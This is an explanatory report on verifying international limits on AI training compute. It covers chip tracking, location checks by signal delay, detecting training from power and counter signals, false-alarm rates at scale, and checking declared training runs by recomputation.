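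Nvidia maintains that the diversion is "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Even if that is true, a verifier would still have reason to worry. Another 30,000 chips would add little to a stock of millions, but under a treaty that limited training to 10²⁶ FLOP, 30,000 hidden chips could do almost enough computation in 90 days to break the limit.

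### Checking location by signal delay

A chip that can prove its identity can also help prove its location. Transformer describes a method using "landmark" servers at known locations. A server sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes. The method relies on the chip's ability to produce attestations, and researchers have demonstrated it on H100s.

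Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia and a landmark server in Singapore receives its reply after 3 milliseconds. If the signals travelled through optical fibre, the chip is no more than about 300 kilometres away. The verifier can rule out Hong Kong, which is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Signals travel faster through air than through glass, so a cautious verifier would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond of round-trip time. This raises the limit to 450 kilometres, which still rules out Hong Kong.

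A slow reply is much less informative. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong, or in Malaysia on a congested network or an indirect route. Replies to several landmark servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within the distance that each delay allows. But a delay sets only an upper limit on distance, so the check can confirm that a chip is near where it should be but cannot prove that it has gone somewhere else.

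The verifier also has to decide what to do about chips that do not reply. Suppose 100,000 chips are registered and on a typical day 2 per cent are switched off, broken or disconnected. If smugglers take 500, the number that fail to reply rises from 2,000 to about 2,500, which may look like an unusually high number of routine faults. The stolen chips would stand out only if they failed to reply for weeks, so the verifier would need to track each chip's history and sometimes send someone to look for it.

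The method also depends on the security of each chip. Scher and Thiergart say the main problem is protecting the chip's private key, the secret number it uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Even a correct location would not show who was using the chip or what they were running on it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, which lawmakers have addressed in a separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act. Location checks would also miss chips that were never in the scheme, including older chips and those from other makers.

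### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced US chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the bill's final version. The defence bill had not passed at that point, so the Act was not yet law.

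The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking chips' location or monitoring inventories that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, according to Infobae, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review. A sworn statement adds a penalty for lying but no independent measurement. Signals are the hardest to evade and, according to a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, the cheapest. How much the Act improves chip inventories would therefore depend largely on which methods the Commerce Department accepts.

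In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies which chips a provider has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The announcement weakens the argument that location tracking is technically impossible, but it does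 not show how well the software would withstand a customer trying to deceive it.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about a fifth of the number that OpenAI alone was estimated to have at the start of 2025. The new requirement applies to only some overseas buyers and not to cloud providers in the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers will face. For now, Fleet Intelligence is a vendor's compliance programme that could supply data to an inventory, but an inventory that relied on it alone would have large gaps.

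### Training across several sites

So far the calculations have assumed that a run takes place at one site. With distributed training, the verifier has to look for smaller buildings:

smallest site worth monitoring ≈ chips needed for the run ÷ number of sites that can train together

The best evidence on whether decentralised training is feasible is what developers have already done. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and even that used advanced AI chips. If a frontier run takes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, the decentralised run took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. But its size depends on what developers have chosen to attempt as well as on what is possible. A company that can build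 one large data centre with fast connections has little reason to spread a run over slow ones. A state trying to hide a run would have a reason, and much more money than the groups that have tried so far.

Distance reduces efficiency because the sites have to exchange updates to the model. For a model with 400 billion parameters, an update at 2 bytes per parameter is 800 gigabytes. Over a link carrying 100 gigabits per second, one exchange takes 64 seconds. If the chips compute for only 6 seconds between exchanges, they spend over 90 per cent of their time waiting. The sites can exchange updates less often, but then their copies of the model diverge, and each operation may contribute less to the final result.

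These two losses affect a compute rule differently. Waiting lowers utilisation, so the developer needs more chips or more time to perform the same number of operations. Poorer learning does not change the operation count but produces a weaker model. A distributed run of 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore break the rule even though a single cluster could have trained an equally capable model with fewer operations.

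If the waiting lowers utilisation from 40 to 25 per cent, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 52,000 H100s instead of 32,500. With ten sites, each would need 5,200 chips and about 7 MW. If the run lasts a year, each site needs only about 1,300 chips and 1.8 MW, so the verifier would have to look for sites a twenty-fifth the size of the original 45 MW one. These utilisation figures are assumptions, and the true figure for a large run over many sites could be better or much worse.

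Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. They expect most large runs to remain in a few big data centres as long as nobody restricts them, but think that an agreement banning such runs would push violators towards covert, distributed ones. They warn that a verifier may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, such as sites with 5,000 chips. The draft treaty's smallest reportable cluster is far smaller, at 16 H100s. A 32,500-chip run would need about 2,000 clusters of that size, even with no loss of efficiency.

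Splitting a run makes the buildings harder to find but requires the developer to obtain more chips, 60 per cent more in the example. This strengthens the case for tracking chips from the factory, because an inventory that could reveal 32,500 missing chips would be more likely to reveal 52,000, wherever they went.

### Plan A's registry

The most ambitious recent proposal for a chip inventory is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends it through a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly, and neither has to trust the other because each can see where the other's chips are.

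Under the plan described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips by instructing the few companies that make them to sell only to licensed customers. They then trace existing chips, starting with those in giant data centres and using the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find the rest. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which both countries' auditors can inspect. Alexander, who wrote some of the material for the plan, reports the group's estimate that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

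That estimate comes from a model of how a competent search might go, not from measured detection rates. A supplement to the plan gives an 80 per cent chance that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the project adds that this figure does not allow for later detection, and that the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

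At 40 per cent utilisation in 16-bit numbers, 1.5 million hidden H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. A stock about 46 times smaller could do it in 90 days. Plan A could work with 1.5 million chips hidden because it is meant to keep a secret project far behind the monitored ones, and the group calculates that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A treaty that forbade any run above 10²⁶ FLOP could not work with that many chips hidden, so an inventory good enough for Plan A may be useless for such a treaty.

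The claim that neither side needs to trust the other is also too strong. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that both countries would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring either has not started or is not on track. For an inventory, trust in the initial declarations seems to be the most serious problem, because if a country left chips out of its first declaration, later checks would compare every count with a wrong total.

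Some readers called Plan A's rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". The Astral Codex Ten essay replies that the rules resemble those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Drug factories and pharmacies already follow similar rules, and most people never notice. Chips should be easier to regulate than medicines because fewer and larger companies make them. The rules would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, according to the essay.

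The registry would not cover phones or laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would consider limiting production or redesigning the devices' chips so they could not train AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that registering expensive industrial equipment amounts to mass surveillance. It is less convincing as a defence of the plan's other measures. Data centres that train models would have to publish the size of their runs and prove what code they were running, and either government could eventually halt the chips remotely. These measures concern how people use the chips, and a government could abuse them without looking inside anyone's home. Baker and colleagues favour verification but warn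 that it could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They would limit verification to activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

Distributed training makes that limit harder to keep. Sixteen H100s cost about $640,000, which a university department or a small company could afford. If verifiers had to track clusters that small, the registry would include many organisations with no plans to train a frontier model, and the comparison with a few large drug manufacturers would no longer hold.

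## Telling training from other work inside a data centre

A verifier that has found a data centre and counted its chips still has to find out what the chips are doing. The firm in the opening example could claim that its 25,000 chips had only run inference. Workload classification is meant to test such claims using outside signals. It works well in experiments on single chips, even against most attempts to disguise the workload. But the main experiments cover at most eight chips at once, and on a large cluster even rare false alarms could add up to thousands an hour.

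### What each kind of work looks like

Training repeats a cycle in which the chips run a forward pass and a backward pass, then update the parameters. In a large run, they also stop to exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model a large run as roughly one cycle a second, with power falling by about 30 per cent during each exchange. A single chip has no exchange to wait for, but Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that its current still dips briefly at each parameter update, probably because the chip is then waiting for its memory.

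Inference on a language model starts with prefill, in which the chip processes the user's prompt at a rate limited mainly by its calculation speed. The chip then generates the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode that is limited mainly by memory speed. Requests arrive irregularly and the server keeps changing which ones it processes together, so power use usually doesn't follow a regular cycle. Computing other than training and inference has no typical power pattern, and some of it repeats as regularly as training.

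Memory use is another clue, because training has to store corrections to the parameters as well as the parameters. But total memory use isn't enough to identify training, since a busy inference server fills its spare memory with users' conversations.

Traffic between chips should also differ, because the backward pass in training sends data from a model's later layers to its earlier ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a network that would let data flow only forwards between groups of chips, but it would probably need custom equipment, and they are unsure how easily an operator could fool it. They doubt that traffic inside a server distinguishes the two kinds of work well, because both split a model across chips. They also consider the number of chips in a job a poor signal for verification between states, because a government could make one large job look like many small ones. None of the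 experiments below classifies work from network traffic alone, so these judgements remain untested.

### Who can take the readings

| Signal | Who can measure it | Can the operator alter the reading? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for a whole site | A utility, or a verifier with its own meter | Not if the meter is sealed, though the operator can change the load | How busy the site is |
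| Current to one chip | A verifier with a probe inside the server | Not if the probe is secure, though the operator can change the work | Possibly the model's design and parameters |
| Traffic between servers | A verifier with taps on the network | The operator can encrypt the traffic | Parameters and customers' data, if unencrypted |
| Memory use and processor counters | Whoever controls the server's software | Yes, unless the hardware protects the readings | How busy the chip is, but not the model or data |

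The counters are the easiest signals to collect, because Nvidia's chips already produce them. A cloud provider can reasonably trust the counters on chips it rents out, since its customers do not control the underlying software. But a regulator cannot trust the counters when the operator owns the chips, because the operator could report invented figures or replay old ones.

An external probe avoids that problem but might leak the secrets that classification is meant to protect. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover models' design and parameters. Site power reveals much less because it mixes the signals of thousands of chips.

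According to Baker and colleagues, fitting network taps to the links between individual chips would be very difficult, while taps between servers are more practical but reveal less. Encryption can hide the contents of the traffic in either case. Requiring unencrypted traffic would give a verifier far more evidence, but it would also give the verifier access to the operator's most valuable data.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

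Most studies record labelled examples of training and other work, then fit a classifier to them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) did this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, using nine counters read once a second. The counters covered power, temperature, memory, clock speeds, processor use and data sent to and from the chip. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours in all. The classifier's accuracy was about 98.2 per cent, and it wrongly flagged as training 3.06 per cent of the time windows that contained none.

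Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training and refitting the classifier. It caught every disguise it had already seen, but its accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent against new disguises designed by someone who had studied how it worked. Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. They attribute this partly to the traffic between chips, but none of their nine counters measures the direct links that carry most of that traffic, so the classifier must have detected the effect indirectly.

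Training on a token takes three times as much computation as running the model on it (inference). The argument that energy use will therefore always reveal training holds only if the number of tokens is known. An outsider doesn't know that number, so the same energy could come from training on a million tokens or inference on three million.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe instead of the chip's own counters. They clamped a coil around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to sense changes in current, and made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Always guessing the most common class would have scored 55 per cent.

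They then recorded training disguised in four ways, and tested each disguise with a classifier fitted to the other three. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the dip at each parameter update raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. In the four models for which they report the slowdown, disguise cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The results are encouraging, but all the inference recordings were of prefill, and a commercial chatbot also spends time on decode.

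### Kimpson's check against permitted work

A classifier trained on known disguises may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different approach. The operator declares what a chip will run, and the verifier flags anything that does not resemble the declared workload, so building the detector requires no examples of forbidden work.

Kimpson used the same kind of coil to record 23.4 hours of current from one H200, spread over several days. The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. The forbidden work was training, either undisguised or hidden in one of five ways. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each window with 25 measurements, such as how the variation in current was spread across frequencies.

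He fitted an isolation forest to the declared windows only. This model splits the windows repeatedly at random and gives high scores to unusual windows, which take few splits to separate from the rest. He then scored separate recordings of declared work and set the threshold at 0.629, which 95 per cent of the scores fell below. The monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold, so that a single odd window would not trigger it.

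The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows of forbidden training, however the training was hidden. Kimpson also ran the monitor for a full test day on which bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, alternated with declared inference on the same chip. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that the recordings captured in full, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, so the other 141 provide the clearest evidence. In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm.

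The chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, and the alarm came during that idle time. It ran inference for only 28.5 minutes, with no alarm. A conventional classifier fitted on the same chip also caught all 188 bursts, but it raised three false alarms in those 28.5 minutes.

The best-hidden training scored as low as 0.658, not far above the threshold separating permitted from forbidden work. The model had only 168 million parameters, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector or include the type that had most often defeated earlier classifiers. A commercial site may serve dozens of models under changing demand, and the verifier would need recordings of all that work. Kimpson did not test the method on such a varied workload.

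An alarm from this check means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI work triggered alarms almost continuously, which is the correct result if nobody declared that work. The check also flagged a run that did the computations for training but discarded every update, so an alarm cannot show that anyone trained a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

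### When the reference recording is wrong

The check uses recordings of declared work as its reference. Some of the recordings are used to train the model to recognise permitted work, and others are used to set the threshold. Mistakes in the reference can cause the check to raise alarms constantly or not at all.

Inspectors might record only decode and forget that the chip will sometimes be idle. When Kimpson tried this, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. Such a monitor is useless, but the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

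The more dangerous mistake is to leave idling out of the recordings used to train the model but include it in those used to set the threshold. The model then gives idling high scores because it was not trained on it. Those scores raise the threshold to 0.786, and hidden training falls below it too. In Kimpson's test, this monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no alarms on declared work, so its log looked as clean as a working monitor's.

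An operator could cause the same silent failure on purpose by training while the verifier makes the reference recording. A little forbidden work is enough to move a threshold set at the 95th percentile. Less than two minutes of training in about half an hour of recordings made the monitor miss the best-hidden run. Including training in the recordings used to fit the model had the same effect, because the model learned to treat training as normal.

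The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and be sure that no training takes place during it. It also needs several sessions, because a monitor using a reference recorded in a few minutes on one day flagged 29 per cent of decode windows from other days. It should then test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This test revealed the fault in the monitor with the misplaced idle recordings, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. Ordinary training did not reveal the fault in the monitor whose threshold a little training had raised, because that monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of it, even though it missed disguised training. The test has to include training that closely resembles permitted work, so the verifier still needs examples of disguised training, though only for testing.

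Classifiers fitted to labelled examples have a similar weakness. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their data and ran them on his own recordings. The version fitted to disguised training detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of prefill as training. The version fitted without disguised training mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of prefill, but missed one of the three runs completely. Kimpson's equipment differed somewhat from theirs, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it shows that 97 per cent accuracy in one laboratory may not carry over to another.

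### False alarms on 30,000 chips

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare. If a site has 30,000 chips, each with its own monitor, the same rate gives:

30,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 3,400 alarms an hour

That is almost one a second, or 82,000 a day. No inspectorate could investigate each one, and a real violation would be easy to miss among them.

However, a single alarm is far too little evidence to fix the rate. If alarms occur independently, Kimpson's 95 per cent upper and lower limits for an idle chip are 0.6 and about 0.006 alarms an hour, or 18,000 and 180 an hour across the site. For a chip serving a model, no alarm in 28.5 minutes is consistent with any rate from zero to 6.3 an hour, or 189,000 across the site. The figure of 3,400 shows the size of the problem but isn't a prediction for a real data centre.

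The other detectors have the same problem. If a verifier ran Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on each chip every 30 seconds, a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent would give about 3.7 false flags per chip per hour, or 110,000 an hour across the site. The verifier could reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence for each flag, but would then miss more training.

If inspectors can investigate ten alarms a day at this site, each chip can raise no more than one false alarm every 72,000 hours on average, or about eight years. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector meets this limit, researchers would need roughly three times as many hours without a false alarm, or 216,000 chip-hours. They could collect that from 1,000 chips in nine days. A government or a large company could afford the experiment, but in chip-hours it would be about 24,000 times as long as Kimpson's recording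 of declared work on the test day.

The verifier could also look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, because a large training run needs thousands. If each chip showed a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, about 30 of the 30,000 would show one at any moment. A training run on 3,000 chips would raise the number of alarms a hundredfold. If false alarms were independent, they would almost never trigger a rule that required at least 100 alarms at once. But they may not be independent, because the reference could become outdated on every chip on the same day if the operator updates its software or starts serving a new model.

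### One meter for a whole site

Putting one meter on the site's power supply, rather than one on each chip, would avoid multiplying the false alarms by the number of chips. It might also make large training runs easier to detect. When 30,000 chips train in step, their power swings add up to 30,000 times the swing of one chip. If the chips' power use fluctuates independently, the swings partly cancel, and their total is typically only about 173 times that of one chip, because it grows with the square root of the number of chips.

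Kimpson and colleagues tested a site meter on simulated power data. Their detector looks for the beat of the training cycle in five-minute windows. The beat drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the detector follows it with a method that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. It divides the window into short frames and looks for the path through them with the highest score:

score = average strength of the beat above the background − a penalty for changes in its frequency

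A real training run produces a strong periodic signal whose frequency drifts slowly. Random variation in inference may also produce strong frequencies in some frames, but these change abruptly between frames, and the detector penalises abrupt changes. It caught at least 96 per cent of windows with undisguised training and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those without a large training run. The meter needed to take only two readings a second, each averaged over at most half a second.

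A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 per cent error rate would still give about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive windows. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the beat. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows, but over a full day the combined test still detected 87 per cent of such runs. In a trial with a model of only 30 million parameters, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model, but if it were, a run that should have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ and cross a threshold of 10²⁶.

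These results are weaker evidence than Kimpson's because they come from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference part of it themselves. At a real site, large batches of inference, some non-AI work and the chips' own power controls may all produce a repeating pattern regular enough to resemble training. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand on the electricity grid could erase this pattern, in which case the verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

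A site meter is also a poor measure of the amount of computation, because the energy needed per operation varies widely with the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that could be consistent with total power consumption. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared format, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format. With the most help they considered giving a verifier, including repeating the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times that capacity. At a site able to perform 10²⁶ FLOP over the period, that would still allow 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work, more than half the EU threshold.

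Power readings could therefore show that a site was training something, but not whether the run was above a threshold. This matters if a rule allows small training runs or fine-tuning, because the detector would respond to those too.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the categories

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which all these methods treat as different activities. Generating the model's attempts at a task is inference, so a chip that does only this should look like it is running inference.

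Generation can take up most of the chips' time. In the earlier example, it took 8 FLOP per parameter for every 6 used in training, and it often uses chips less efficiently. If utilisation is 10 per cent during generation and 40 per cent during training, generation takes 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 units of chip time and training takes 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15. A perfect classifier would then label 84 per cent of the chip time as inference, although all of it went into producing the new model.

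Checking the current against declared work does not solve this. If the operator declares that a group of chips is serving customers, but the chips are using the same model and software to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, the current may still match the declaration. The two uses differ in where the outputs go, so the verifier would have to follow the traffic to the chips that update the model, or examine the work itself.

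Ansari expects the boundary to weaken for other reasons too. Classification depends on training and inference leaving different signatures, which may become more alike as the designs of the two converge. Models are also gaining more of their ability from computation during use, which a detector built to find training would ignore. If a rule counts the generation of training data towards training compute, as the European Commission's guidelines do for private synthetic data, a verifier must be able to tell what inference was for, and no signal in the table above shows that directly.

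### Open telemetry and a shared test body

Research on classification lacks labelled recordings from large clusters. Frontier companies are unlikely to publish what they run on their clusters, and independent researchers usually have only a few chips. One proposal is for publicly funded clusters to publish readings from their chips' counters, along with a description of each job. Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and is used to train an openly documented model called Apertus, could be the first to do so.

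The archive would grow into a shared testing body, somewhat like the international bureau that maintains standards for weights and measures. Researchers could compare detectors on the same recordings, try to defeat those detectors, and later add power probes and network taps. The proposal was inspired by volunteers who built an independent network to monitor Europe's Galileo navigation satellites after an outage in 2019. However, nobody was trying to deceive those volunteers, and Galileo broadcasts its signal to everyone, while readings from chip counters stay inside the data centre unless the operator releases them.

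Voluntary publication would mostly cover clusters that nobody suspects, and a company might join to argue that it needed no stricter checks. The archive therefore should not be treated as verification, but it is no less useful for testing detectors. Ten thousand chips running known, permitted work would produce 240,000 chip-hours in a day, more than the 216,000 needed in the false-alarm example. The chips would have to run many different kinds of inference, because 10,000 copies of the same job would reveal little about how well a detector works at a commercial site.

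## Checking a declared run by repeating or proving parts of it

Outside signals can suggest that chips are training something, but not which model, on what data or for how many operations. If the operator has declared the run and kept records of it, a verifier can check those details by repeating some of the work and comparing the results. This method, called recomputation, can catch false statements about a declared run using a small fraction of the run's compute, but it cannot by itself reveal an undeclared run.

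### The procedure

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model that let them resume after a failure. Two neighbouring checkpoints and the data used between them form a segment that someone else can repeat. The check then has five steps:

1. For each segment, the operator keeps the starting checkpoint, the order of the training data and the parameters at the end.
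2. The operator sends the verifier hashes of these records and of the training code, so that any later change would show.
3. The verifier picks segments at random.
4. The operator loads the records for those segments onto machines that both sides trust. The machines confirm that the records match the hashes, then repeat the training.
5. The machines compare the result with the recorded parameters and report whether they agree.

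*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking researchers' training runs, includes the optimiser state in each checkpoint. This state holds the running averages that the training method uses to decide each update, so a repeat without it would produce different updates. The scheme combines the checkpoints' hashes into a Merkle tree, a structure in which one short code covers all the checkpoints but anyone can still confirm a single one. It then picks segments using a random number that doesn't exist until after the operator has committed to the checkpoints, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain, so the operator cannot know in advance which segments will be checked.

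Storing a checkpoint for every segment takes a lot of space. If each of Llama 3.1 405B's parameters takes 12 bytes with its optimiser state, one checkpoint is about 4.9 terabytes, and a run with 100,000 segments produces 490 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces this by drawing the segments to be checked after each epoch, or pass through the data, and letting the researcher delete the rest. Large language models may see most of their data only once, so segments would have to be drawn more often in a frontier run. With a daily draw over 150 days, the operator would store one day's checkpoints at a time, about 3.3 petabytes, and keep two segments from each day, or 300 in total.

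Repeating a segment also settles several of the counting problems described earlier. The verifier can see the number of active parameters, the context length, the number format and the number of tokens in the segment. It can then calculate how many operations the segment took and check that the declared total follows from the number of segments.

### From ownership disputes to compute rules

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed this kind of check to settle who owns a model. Only the party that trained the model should have a full history of its checkpoints and data, and forging that history should take a thief more work than training a model. The verifier checks that the starting parameters look random, repeats selected segments of the training run, and accepts them if the results are close enough to the recorded checkpoints.

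Researchers later showed that they could spoof early versions of the scheme. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to rules on large training runs, where the opponent is more capable than a thief. Shavit pointed out that the operator knows the true history because it did the training. It may also be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the original run. Shavit therefore set the harder goal of showing that the declared history is the one that produced the model, but left open how to do this with provable security.

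He did suggest requirements that would make a false history harder to construct. The operator should generate the starting parameters from a short seed with a known random-number generator, so that the verifier can confirm that the run did not start from an already trained model. The operator should also commit to its settings and data before training, when it does not yet know what parameters the run will produce. The verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that the operator has to commit to a history without knowing which tests it will face.

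Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested some of these ideas experimentally. Repeating every segment of training takes too much compute, so they looked for a test that needs less. They found that a model briefly has lower error on data it has just trained on than on similar data it has not seen, and the difference is usually greatest at the next checkpoint. A verifier can look for this peak by running the saved checkpoints on a small sample of the declared data, with no training.

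The verifier can also use the peak to estimate how much declared data the operator skipped. For each item, the verifier calculates how much the model's memorisation of it increased during the segment, then finds the score below which 10 per cent of unseen items fall. If the operator used all the declared data, very few declared items should fall below that score. If 2 per cent do, the operator skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20 per cent, of the segment's data. The estimate does not cover undeclared data that the operator added, which the verifier would have to catch by repeating the segment.

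Choi and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 and in models from the Pythia family, and it was clearer in models with a billion parameters than in those with 70 million. Their checks added as little as 1.3 per cent to the computation of the original run. Their methods address the published attacks on proof-of-learning that work at scale, but Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics without a proof of security. They also assume that the developer can trust the verifier with its data and model.

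To protect confidentiality, Shavit proposes a small "trusted cluster", disconnected from outside networks, where the operator's records can be tested without the verifier seeing them. Two rival states may struggle to agree on machines that neither has tampered with. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, proposes that each side use hardware it trusts, repeat the calculations on several different machines and compare the results. It also proposes physical barriers around the machines so that only the agreed result gets out.

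More recent schemes differ in when the operator commits. In *OVIG* (2026), the operator commits to its checkpoints after training, but a public task description fixes the data order and the method beforehand, so the operator has few choices to adjust afterwards. A frontier developer would probably not publish its recipe, but it could commit to a hash of it.

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into any of these schemes, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Shavit notes that an operator cannot commit to such data in advance. The operator could instead commit to the tasks, the software and the random seeds, and the verifier would repeat both the generation and the training. A verifier that repeated only the parameter updates would not check the generation, which took 57 per cent of the computation in the earlier example.

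### How many segments to check

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, each check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a true one. The probability that 300 checks all pick true ones is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the verifier finds at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. For the same confidence, it would need 29 checks if 10 per cent of the segments were false and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent were.

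The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so shorter segments reduce the amount of computation to repeat. If the earlier run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 25,000 chips is divided into 10,000 segments of about 22 minutes each, 300 checks repeat 3 per cent of the run, which would occupy a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s for almost four months. With 100,000 segments of about two minutes each, the same 300 checks repeat 0.3 per cent and take about 11 days, but the operator has to save the training state ten times as often.

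The 95 per cent figure depends on several assumptions:

- The operator committed to every segment before the verifier chose any of them.
- The choice was random, and the operator could not influence or predict it.
- A false segment always fails the check. If it fails only half the time, the chance of detection after 300 checks drops from 95 to 78 per cent.
- The operator cannot withhold a chosen segment without consequences. If it may claim that a checkpoint was lost, it can protect the segments that would fail, so the verifier has to count missing records as failures.

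Sampling is best at catching violations that affect much of a run. With 300 checks, an operator that falsified 0.1 per cent of its segments would escape detection 74 per cent of the time. For this run, 0.1 per cent is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes little difference to the declared total. But a small amount of forbidden training data could matter a great deal under a rule about what a model may learn. Choi and colleagues accept this limitation and focus on catching training histories that misstate a substantial part of the data.

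### Why honest repeats may not match exactly

Two machines can run the same training code on the same data and get slightly different parameters. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so they round after each operation, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds the resulting 0.8 to 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

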